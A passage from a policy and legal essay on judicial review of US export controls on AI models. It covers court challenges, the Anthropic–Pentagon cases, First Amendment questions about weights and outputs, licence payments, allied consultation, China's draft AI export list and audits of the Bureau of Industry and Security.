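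The other exception covers disputes that end too quickly for courts to resolve but are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. The D.C. Circuit generally treats anything shorter than two years as too quick, so 18 days would easily qualify. Legion would also have had to show that Commerce was likely to cut off its access to a model again. Kessler's July warning to developers about the "tools at our disposal" would have been useful evidence. The government could have replied that Anthropic had fixed the weakness and that any later order would rest on different facts.

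Legion gave up the chance to test these arguments when it dropped the case. A claim for lost revenue could have kept the dispute alive, but the United States can usually block such claims because it has not consented to them.

### Security decisions that courts have reviewed

Courts do examine national security decisions when they have a way to do so. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered President Obama's order requiring a Chinese-owned American company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Obama issued the order after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases for security risks.

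The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's action, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company, Ralls, could still challenge the procedure under the Constitution. Officials had to tell Ralls about the action, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond. The court did not question the president's view of the danger, and Ralls later settled.

Congress provided for judicial review in the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or have it barred from the United States. Any challenge had to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the law in December 2024. The Supreme Court also upheld it the next month, in *TikTok v. Garland*. Although TikTok lost, judges examined the government's security reasons and explained publicly why they accepted them.

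The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" is a closer comparison, because officials decide which companies to name and the companies can sue under the APA. On August 7, 2026, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the judge found factual deficiencies in all three of the Pentagon's reasons. Under ECRA, a company could not have challenged the June letter over factual deficiencies without also showing that the letter violated the Constitution or a clear statutory limit.

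#### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

The "supply chain risk" label came out of a contract dispute. Anthropic let the military use Claude but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses and applied the label after it refused. Anthropic sued in both California and the D.C. Circuit on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two statutes with different procedures for judicial review.

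On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated the APA. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the Pentagon finalized the label, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

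Lin rejected Anthropic's separate ultra vires challenge to the president's order that all agencies stop using its products, because the company had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority. Anthropic won on nearly all its other claims, but ultra vires claims are the type that ECRA leaves most clearly open.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a security risk. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned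 that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

Neither case was clearly over by late November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost, arguing that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

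### Classified evidence and deference

The government can often show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the company on the other side. IEEPA expressly allows this in sanctions cases. Federal judges do not need security clearances, so they can read the evidence in a secure room. But the company then has to answer claims it has never seen, and nobody can point out mistakes in them to the judge.

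Courts have found partial remedies for the government's use of classified evidence. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury Department had violated an Oregon charity's rights by not trying to give it an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. A court can also decide a case on the public record alone, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case even though the government had filed classified material.

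A court can also err by ignoring classified evidence. The drone maker DJI challenged its inclusion on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and a trial judge ruled for the Pentagon. On August 14 the D.C. Circuit sent part of the case back because the judge had wrongly relied only on unclassified material to conclude that DJI contributed to China's defense industry, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*. DJI remains on the list in the meantime (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

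The government can sometimes keep evidence out of a case altogether by invoking the state secrets privilege. The judge may dismiss a case that cannot continue without that evidence.

Judges usually defer to officials' predictions about danger, but they have less reason to defer on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. But the Court based that duty on the APA's section on judicial review, which does not apply to actions under ECRA. In an ultra vires case, Commerce can win with a reading that the judge thinks is wrong, as long as it is not plainly wrong. That standard could decide a dispute over whether hosted access is an export.

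### A review procedure for model controls

Congress has come close before to opening export decisions to court review. In June 1990 the House passed a bill that would have allowed APA review of nearly everything except decisions about what belongs on the control list. The George H. W. Bush administration objected, partly because of the provisions on courts. Congress later passed the Export Facilitation Act, and Bush pocket-vetoed it that November, Cordell reports.

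A new law could require Commerce to give the court a written record within a few days of restricting a model. The record would contain the technical tests, the legal basis and the narrower options officials considered. Officials would have to mark anything they wrote after the decision. In the California case, the dates on the documents helped Judge Lin conclude that the Pentagon had probably written its reasons to fit a decision it had already made.

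Congress could also send every challenge to one court, as it did with challenges to the TikTok law. This would prevent two courts from giving conflicting orders about the same control, and the judges would gain experience with AI evidence. The D.C. Circuit is the obvious candidate, but appeals courts do not normally hear witnesses. If the parties disagree about what a model can do, the federal trial court in Washington would be a better place to start.

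The court would also need deadlines. The recent cases took far longer than the June control lasted, even though the D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case. The table counts days from the filing of each suit.

| Case | Ruling on temporary relief | Final ruling by that court |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in California | Granted by day 18 | Day 171, mostly for Anthropic |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | Refused on day 30 | Day 200, for the government |
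| TikTok in the D.C. Circuit | None before the final ruling | Day 213, for the government |

US surveillance law has a faster procedure. When the government orders a communications company to help it collect foreign intelligence, the company can challenge the order before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. A judge must make an initial review within five days of receiving the case and, if the challenge has merit, decide it within 30 days. Under the same deadlines, a judge could have made an initial review of the June letter while the models were still offline. The Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes, so Congress could not fix a slow procedure by telling judges to rule after a control has ended.

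Lawyers with security clearances could challenge secret evidence on behalf of companies and customers who are not allowed to see it. The surveillance court can already appoint cleared outside experts to argue difficult questions, and Britain uses special advocates in closed hearings. A cleared lawyer usually cannot discuss the evidence with the client. This is a serious handicap for a model developer, whose engineers may be the only people who can explain what a test result means. The executive also decides who gets a clearance, so officials could delay a case by processing a lawyer's application slowly. A standing list of lawyers who already hold clearances would prevent this.

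A review law should also let customers sue. Anthropic's response to the June letter suggests that a developer may prefer to negotiate, even when it publicly disagrees with the government.

### Delay, expertise and leaks

A lawsuit does not suspend a control unless a judge orders it, and judges may refuse. This weakens officials' long-standing argument that lawsuits would hold up urgent controls. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's label while considering Anthropic's case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

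Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures, and more than five months later she noted that the government had not identified any harm from the suspension. This gives only limited reassurance about suspending export controls, because the Pentagon could still choose not to buy Claude, whereas nobody can retrieve model weights once they have gone abroad. Congress could therefore bar judges from suspending controls on weights before a final ruling, but let them suspend controls on hosted access.

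Cordell argues that exporters would not flood the courts, because litigation is expensive, plaintiffs must have standing, and they must normally use the agency's own procedures first. Controls on widely used models are also rare. A single one could still lead many customers to sue, which is another reason to send the cases to one court.

The objection that judges lack expertise is more serious. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agrees that national security should not end judicial review. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Judges can easily miss such operational problems, and they have no special ability to tell a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one.

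Yet the same case shows that a lawsuit can expose technical errors. On March 17, a Pentagon official told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, the official dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other similarly opaque AI models. Lin could notice the change without being an engineer because Anthropic's engineers could challenge the claim and officials had to defend it. In a dispute over a model control, a judge could also appoint an independent expert to repeat the government's test.

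Officials also fear that court cases will leak secrets, such as how an unfixed jailbreak works. Courts can reduce that risk by sealing the technical evidence and limiting who may read it, as they do with other classified material. In most jailbreak cases, the judge could release the evidence once the developer had fixed the flaw, whereas the identity of an intelligence source might have to stay secret for decades.

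## Safeguards for speech, research, competition and foreign relations

ECRA still allows constitutional claims. People use AI models to write, program and exchange ideas, so the most natural claim against a license requirement is that it violates the First Amendment. Courts have heard that argument since the 1990s, in cases about encryption software and printable guns, but have never finally settled it. The Constitution gives less protection to foreign scientists, competing developers and allied governments, so Congress would have to write most of their safeguards.

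### What courts decided about code

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops people from speaking or publishing, rather than punishing them afterward. US courts presume such measures are unconstitutional. They are especially suspicious of licenses, because an official who can refuse permission for almost any reason can hide censorship, and speakers who need that official's approval censor themselves.

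Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license for his academic paper, his source code and a set of instructions in English. He sued, and Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech, the first ruling of its kind, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In December she held that the licensing system lacked adequate safeguards.

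Shortly before that ruling, President Clinton had moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which then adopted similar rules under the EAR. Bernstein challenged those too and won 2–1 in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer. The majority replied that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs, and that code does not lose its protection because it is also useful.

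The majority judged the licensing process by the standards of *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor may delay a work only for a short, specified time, and that a court must be able to review the decision quickly. It also held that the censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the law allows the censor to suppress the work.

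The EAR had no firm time limit and no judicial review. Officials had 90 days to decide on a license or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". Officials could refuse whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. The majority thought this standard hardly limited them.

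The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Courts still cite the opinion, although it is not binding precedent.

The other encryption cases ended just as inconclusively. The State Department allowed Philip Karn to export a printed book containing source code, but not a diskette of the same code. He lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where Judge Charles Richey complained that the case was an example of courts becoming "needlessly invoked". The switch to the Commerce Department came before Karn's appeal was decided, and the case went back to the district court in 1997.

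Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, had more success in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it did not decide whether the license requirement was constitutional, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the relaxed rules.

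#### Printable guns

In 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. The State Department treated the posting as an export because foreigners could download the files. The company took them down and sued in 2015. A federal appeals court refused to let it post them while the case continued, citing a "very strong public interest in national defense and national security". The court did not decide whether the files were speech.

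In 2018 the department reversed its position, settling the case and announcing a "temporary modification" of its control list that allowed publication. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later and won in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington canceled the modification because the department had not given Congress the 30 days' notice that the arms export statute requires. The department had also failed to explain why it no longer believed its warnings, repeated as recently as April 2018, that foreigners could use such files for terrorism and assassination.

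The administration then transferred most gun files from the State Department to Commerce. Commerce added a clause to the EAR that keeps the files under control even after someone posts them online. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia challenged the transfer under the APA. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), holding that Congress had exempted both departments' decisions from APA review. After the transfer took effect, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed Defense Distributed's speech claims against the State Department as moot. After eight years, no court had issued a final ruling on whether requiring an export license for the files violated the First Amendment.

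### Are weights, outputs and hosted access speech?

Defense Distributed also challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give printable-gun code to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause rejected the idea that all code is speech. She noted that nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even though doing so may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery. People who distribute code must show that they are using it to express or communicate something. Judges should consider whether humans can read the code, who sends it to whom and for what purpose, and what it communicates. The company lost because it had described its files too vaguely for the court to apply this test.

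The Supreme Court may decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", as Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to. The docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) shows that New Jersey at first declined to respond, then filed its opposition on November 25 after the Court requested a response.

#### Model weights

Whether model weights are speech under the Third Circuit's test would depend on who sends them and why. A file of billions of numbers conveys almost nothing to a human reader. Like object code, it functions only when a computer runs it, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left object code out of its ruling for Bernstein. A company that copies weights to its own data center in Singapore to give customers there faster answers is not communicating an idea to anyone.

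A university group that posts weights alongside a paper has a much stronger First Amendment claim, because other scientists use the weights to check its results and study how the model works. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a dispute over software for unlocking DVDs, another federal appeals court presumed that the First Amendment covers even object code when one programmer shares it with another.

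But the defendant in *Corley*, who had posted the code online, still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court upheld the law because it targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. Commerce could similarly defend a control on weights by saying it targets a model's ability to break into computers. If the university group proved that weights are speech, a court would review the control seriously but might still uphold it.

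#### Outputs

A model's answers look more like speech, because people read them, but it is less clear whose speech they are. A developer can argue that it shaped the answers by choosing the training data and the model's rules, as a publisher shapes a magazine. But the developer does not know what the model will answer. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

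The same judge let the chatbot company rely on its users' right to receive the output. The Supreme Court recognized a similar right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad. But this argument works poorly against an export control, because the users with the clearest rights are those in the United States. The French student in Boston could claim a right to read Fable's answers, but the user in Paris could not. If the developer is the speaker, the audience's location matters much less. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit said that cutting a speaker off from foreign listeners still burdens the speaker's rights.

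Some model outputs are never read by a person, such as the commands an AI agent sends to break into a server. The *Corley* court held that instructions to a computer are never protected. An explanation of how the break-in works is closer to a technical manual. A control limited to what a model can do as an agent would therefore raise fewer First Amendment problems than a control on everything it can tell people.

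#### Hosted access

The June letter restricted hosted access, and therefore restricted recipes and tax advice along with hacking. The government's best defense is that export licensing is a general law covering machine tools as well as software, like the building permit a newspaper needs for a new printing plant. The Ninth Circuit rejected this defense in Bernstein's case because the rules dealt specifically with encryption software. Lutnick's letter was even more specific because it named two models. A judge who treated access as speech could find that a fear of cyberattacks did not justify cutting off every other use. Commerce would answer that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate out the dangerous uses.

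#### Informational materials

IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" protects some of the same interests as the First Amendment, and ECRA incorporates that exemption. Congress barred the president from restricting the import or export of such materials "directly or indirectly" and in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this wording to block Commerce Department restrictions on TikTok. The department said it was regulating business transactions, not videos, but the judges found that this would still indirectly restrict what users shared.

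Anthropic's customers could argue that a ban on access to Fable likewise restricts the text it produces. The weak point in that argument is that Treasury's sanctions rules protect only "preexisting" materials, as Harvard Law Review notes, whereas a model writes its answer after the customer asks. Under that reading, a finished file of weights would qualify for the exemption more easily than the answers, although the answers look far more like the books and films Congress had in mind. Congress could settle this by specifying whether the exemption covers text that a model generates on request.

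### Freedman safeguards for model controls

If courts treat access to a model as speech, the Commerce Department's licensing process has the same defects it had in 1999. Officials can refer an application to the president after 90 days, an internal appeal has no firm deadline, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply.

The government has had a better answer since *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). The Supreme Court held in that case that content-neutral permit systems need not follow the *Freedman* procedures, though they need clear standards and effective judicial review. Commerce could argue that it controls what a model can do, regardless of any opinion the model might express. A challenger could reply that a rule against explaining software flaws regulates content.

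Congress could adopt the *Freedman* safeguards without waiting for a court ruling. Officials could block a hosted model immediately, but only for a fixed period such as 14 days. The block would then end unless they asked a judge for an extension and proved that the danger still existed.

The most important part of this design is that the government must start the case. In 1990 three justices suggested that officials need not go to court when the applicant has a strong reason to sue. Anthropic had a strong reason to sue in June but apparently chose to negotiate, so a law that merely allows developers to sue might do little.

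Publishing weights needs a different schedule, because an extension is useless once the file is public. A judge could keep the block in place until the hearing ended, but the government would have to meet a higher standard to make it permanent. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, two justices would have required proof that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government did not claim that Snuffle was that dangerous. It might be able to prove such damage for a model that reliably helped untrained people make biological weapons.

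### Published work and fundamental research

Two exclusions in the EAR protect most academic work without researchers having to sue. The first, 15 C.F.R. 734.7, covers unclassified technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website counts as publishing. The exclusion also covers sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors or journal reviewers in order to publish it.

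A developer can normally rely on this exclusion if it lets anyone download its weights, but perhaps not if it forbids users to share their copies. It is doubtful that Anthropic could rely on it for Fable 5, because many people could use the model but none of them received a copy. The Harvard essay nevertheless calls the exclusion a "plausible out" for Anthropic because it covers widely disseminated software.

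Another question is whether information counts as published if the publisher lacked permission. The State Department once argued that it does not, in a dispute over its separate rules for military technology. Stagg, a law firm that specializes in export controls, wanted to teach with technical examples from libraries and bookstores but feared prosecution. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the Second Circuit held that the firm needed no license because the rules plainly exclude information in the public domain, however it got there. The court did not rule on material found only on the internet, which is where stolen weights would probably appear. It dismissed Stagg's First Amendment claim as moot because its ruling had removed the threat of prosecution.

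The *Stagg* decision also helps classify model outputs. The judges held that public facts remain public when someone merely collects them, but new technical content may need a license. A model that quotes three textbooks is collecting public facts, but it adds new technical content if it corrects a flaw in their missile design. The government argued that an expert who collects public facts to apply them to a weapon can create controlled information by doing so. The court left that question open, and a sufficiently capable model might fit the government's description of an expert.

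Researchers cannot rely too heavily on the publication exclusion, because Commerce wrote it and can change it. The department has already made exceptions to it for some encryption software and for gun files that are ready to load into a 3D printer. It could do the same for model weights above a certain size, and a university could not challenge the change under the APA.

Congress could prevent this by writing the exclusion into ECRA, with an exception that lets officials block named weights under the court procedure described above. Without that exception, officials could do nothing about a dangerous model before its release. The statute would still bar a standing license requirement for open-weight publication as a whole.

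#### Fundamental research

The other exclusion, 15 C.F.R. 734.8, covers technology and software from fundamental research. This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The exclusion reflects a 1985 directive by President Reagan, which made classification the main way to restrict federally funded basic research. A sponsor may briefly review a paper to protect patents or trade secrets, but the work does not qualify if the sponsor can forbid publication.

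This exclusion protects a university's results but not the controlled tools it uses to get them. If Commerce requires a license for foreign access to a model, a graduate student from India needs one even if she plans to publish everything she learns from it. The exclusion also does little for the leading AI companies, which keep many of their methods secret.

Congress could create an exception for access to hosted models by universities and independent safety researchers. The provider would keep the weights, record how researchers used the model, and suspend any account that looked suspicious. Someone might still use a research account to find ways around the safeguards, but finding those weaknesses is one purpose of safety research. Anthropic learned of the June problem because Amazon researchers had looked for it.

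#### Foreign staff

For a release inside the United States, the EAR classify a foreign person by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Someone with a US green card does not count as foreign. Two people with the same job may therefore need different treatment, and one of them may stop needing a license on the day the immigration service approves an application.

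Officials have reason to worry about theft by insiders. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets. But screening by citizenship is a crude way to identify potential thieves, because it excludes many harmless researchers and misses any American whom a foreign government has recruited.

Companies can also face penalties for being too cautious. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens. A laboratory that receives an unclear order therefore risks violating export law by keeping a foreign engineer on a project and employment law by removing her.

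An order that restricts a model should specify how it applies to the developer's existing staff. The simplest safeguard is to exempt employees who already passed the company's security checks, unless officials have specific evidence against them. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5, but only after two weeks.

### Payments for licenses

Export controls can distort competition when officials ask companies for something in return for permission to export. In August 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China if the company gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December he extended this offer to the more powerful H200, at 25 percent, with similar terms for AMD and Intel.

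Under section 4815(c) of ECRA, "no fee may be charged" in connection with an application for an export license. In January 2026, the administration changed the 25 percent charge to an import tariff. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The government collects the tariff when the chips enter the United States. A presidential proclamation exempts nearly all chips that stay in the country, so the tariff falls almost entirely on those bound for China.

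Dong argues that this is still a license fee, though it is collected in a different place. She also argues that it is a tax, which only Congress can impose. Trump had said of the earlier deal that he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something", which does not sound like a charge to cover processing costs. The Constitution separately prohibits taxes on "Articles exported from any State". That argument is stronger for the H200, which the administration required Nvidia to route through the United States, than for the H20, which Nvidia could ship directly from Taiwan.

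The government replies that a tariff is not a license fee, and that Congress has authorized tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court's February ruling against the president's emergency tariffs does not settle the matter, because it concerned a different statute. But it is hard to see how chips only passing through the country could threaten national security as imports when nearly all the chips that stay are exempt.

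Whether or not it is legal, the arrangement gives the government a financial reason to approve exports, because officials who refuse a license on security grounds also give up a quarter of the sale. It also burdens competitors unevenly, since Nvidia can afford to pay for access to the Chinese market while a smaller company with thinner profits might have to stay out. Dong points out that American customers may lose too, because chips made for China use manufacturing capacity that could have served them.

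The ban in Section 4815(c) would not cover the kind of bargain most likely to arise over an AI model. When the June control ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and some of its computing power. Nobody has shown that officials demanded this. If they had, the department could say that the commitment was voluntary, that it did not involve money, and that there was no license application. Congress could extend the ban to anything of value that officials obtain in return for granting a license or lifting a control. Officials could still require safeguards that reduce the danger, such as a better classifier, as long as they published the terms.

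### Equal treatment of developers

The complaint that officials singled out Anthropic rests on Anthropic's finding that other companies' models could do the same things. The government has not publicly confirmed or disproved this finding, and an equal-treatment rule would require it to do so. When officials restrict a model because of some ability, they would have to run the same test on every comparable publicly available model, then either restrict those models too or explain in writing why they did not.

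There could be good explanations for treating comparable models differently. One model might work more quickly or need less expert help, or its developer might have already fixed the flaw. If the comparable model is a Chinese one that anyone can download, officials could not restrict it, but they would have to explain what the control on the American model still achieved. The tests need not take long, since Anthropic compared several models within 18 days while also working on a new classifier.

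The danger is that officials would respond by restricting more models. Anthropic warned that applying the standard used in its case to every company would nearly stop new releases. But a standard that officials would not apply to the whole industry is probably a bad standard for one company. Officials would be more likely to notice this if they had to write down the consequences.

Written reasons also make it harder to change policy without explanation. Judge Lasnik could cancel the State Department's release of the gun files because the department's earlier warnings were on the record. Officials published so little about the June control that the next administration will have few findings to address if it changes the policy.

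Officials should also disclose who complained. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also competes with it by developing its own Nova models. Its warning may still be correct, and companies with technical staff and commercial ties are often the first to find a flaw. But Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. At a minimum, the developer and the congressional committees should learn which company complained, what it stands to gain and what evidence it supplied. If the government fears that disclosure would discourage warnings, it could keep the name from the public.

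Developers may be reluctant to ask for any of this. In the encryption dispute, the Ninth Circuit cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had an incentive not to criticize the system because they depended on the officials who ran it. Congress should therefore make these duties automatic, so that officials must give the explanation even if the company never requests it.

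### Allies and bargaining

The June letter treated British and Russian citizens the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the British government had no special status under the order. When Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for trusted partners on June 26, the listed organizations were American. A power company in Ohio could again use the model to find weaknesses in its systems, but one in Ontario on the same electricity grid could not.

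An exception for allies would have been possible in principle, since the AI Diffusion Rule listed 18 partner countries. The risk that hostile users might open false accounts in those countries is a better argument for identity checks than for treating every ally as an adversary. Allied governments would also be more willing to carry out those checks if their own citizens gained something from them.

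Export controls can also become terms in trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries at least half owned by them. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce in which China suspended its own new controls on rare earth metals. BIS has since extended the suspension. The truce may have been worth it for American manufacturers that needed the metals. But officials had presented the rule as necessary for national security, and it is hard to ask allies to bear the cost of such a rule if Washington may trade it away weeks later.

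Courts can do little about this because they defer heavily to the president in foreign affairs. Section 4817 already directs the State Department to propose controls on emerging technologies to international export-control groups. But those groups work slowly and usually by consensus, so an ally could lose access to a model months before the groups discussed the restriction.

Congress could require officials to consult close allies before a standing control on models takes effect, and within three days of an emergency control. An ally might know that its hospitals depend on the model, or have test results that contradict the American ones. Consultation also increases the chance of a leak, so officials could explain the reasons for a control without revealing how to exploit the flaw that prompted it.

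Officials should send the congressional committees a short foreign-relations statement with any control that lasts more than a few weeks. They would identify the allied governments and essential services that lost access, explain why exempting them would be unsafe, and say what those users were likely to use instead. Officials would also have to disclose whether the control was under discussion in trade talks. This part could be classified, since the president could reasonably want to keep it from the other side. Members could then judge whether the control was a security measure, a bargaining chip or both.

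#### China's draft list

Americans may soon face similar controls. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology.

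The Chinese draft therefore restricts hosted access less than the June letter does. A programmer in Chicago could keep using a model that runs on a server in China, though a company might need permission to install the same model in Chicago. China also published its proposal before adopting it, while Lutnick's letter took effect at once and in private. But according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026), Chinese companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. They also have no independent court where they can challenge the ministry for overreaching.

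China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. American officials say something similar about their own controls. China has used such a list for leverage before. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing TikTok's owner to sell the app, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say in any sale.

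The exemption for technology that is already public limits the immediate harm to Americans who use open-weight Chinese models, because they can keep the copies they have. It would protect them less if Beijing discouraged companies from publishing the next version. The United States could object that such a decision was secret, arbitrary or a bargaining tactic. That objection would be stronger if US officials had to give reasons for their own controls, treat similar models alike and consult the countries they cut off.

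## Independent review bodies: what they can do and what they need

Written reasons for a control are more useful if someone outside the Commerce Department can check them. Outside reviewers can audit how the department runs its controls, test the technical evidence, review a particular order, and advise on whether the whole system makes sense. The United States has auditors and a technical evaluator, but the evaluator belongs to the department that issues the orders. No independent body reviews individual "is informed" letters or is charged with assessing model controls as a whole.

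### Auditing the agency

GAO's opinion on the Diffusion Rule was a legal ruling, but most of GAO's work is auditing. *Export Controls* (2025) is a 16-month GAO audit of whether BIS had enough staff and whether it shared information with the departments that help it review license applications. GAO analyzed budgets, staffing and workloads since fiscal 2013 and interviewed officials at BIS, Defense, Energy and State.

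BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. More than half of the new positions went to an office that guards American communications networks against foreign technology. The branch that processes export licenses gained only one position, going from 217 to 218, although applications grew by 53 percent in the decade to 2023, to almost 38,000. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016. When GAO asked for the model behind a newer estimate, BIS did not provide it.

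Officials at the Departments of Defense and Energy said few of their staff could open the classified website where BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers. Reviewing departments had sometimes recommended refusing an application just to start a formal dispute, because BIS shares more information at that stage. If Defense sometimes has to start a dispute to see a file on a chip buyer, an outside body reviewing controls on AI models will need a firm legal right to the evidence.

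Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond to them further. GAO lists all four as open.

Commerce also has an inspector general, who audits the department from inside and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined BIS's checks on goods that had already reached China and Hong Kong. In these checks, an officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS approved 642 of these visits over five fiscal years, during which there were more than nine million exports.

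The auditors found 99 checks still open in BIS's records. In 23 cases, nobody had made the visit. Staff had left the other 76 open past the bureau's own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put buyers with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. Managers did not know about the backlog until the audit, partly because their software could not send reminders.

BIS accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that these visits are only one part of enforcement. That is a fair objection to the wording, but the inspector general replied that the visits are BIS's main way of confirming where goods end up. At BIS's request, the auditors removed sensitive details from the public version, so readers can see that the 23 unchecked cases involved goods worth $1.75 million but not what the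 goods were. The numbers and conclusions are still public, which shows that a report can be useful even when some details are secret.

Neither audit assessed whether any control was justified, and both took far too long to help with an emergency order. The inspector general's staff began work in July 2024 and published their results 11 days after the June letter to Anthropic. Audits are better suited to lasting controls. A hosted model involves no shipment to inspect, so auditors could instead sample accounts to see whether the provider had identified its users correctly and whether BIS had ever checked this.

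### Checking the technical evidence

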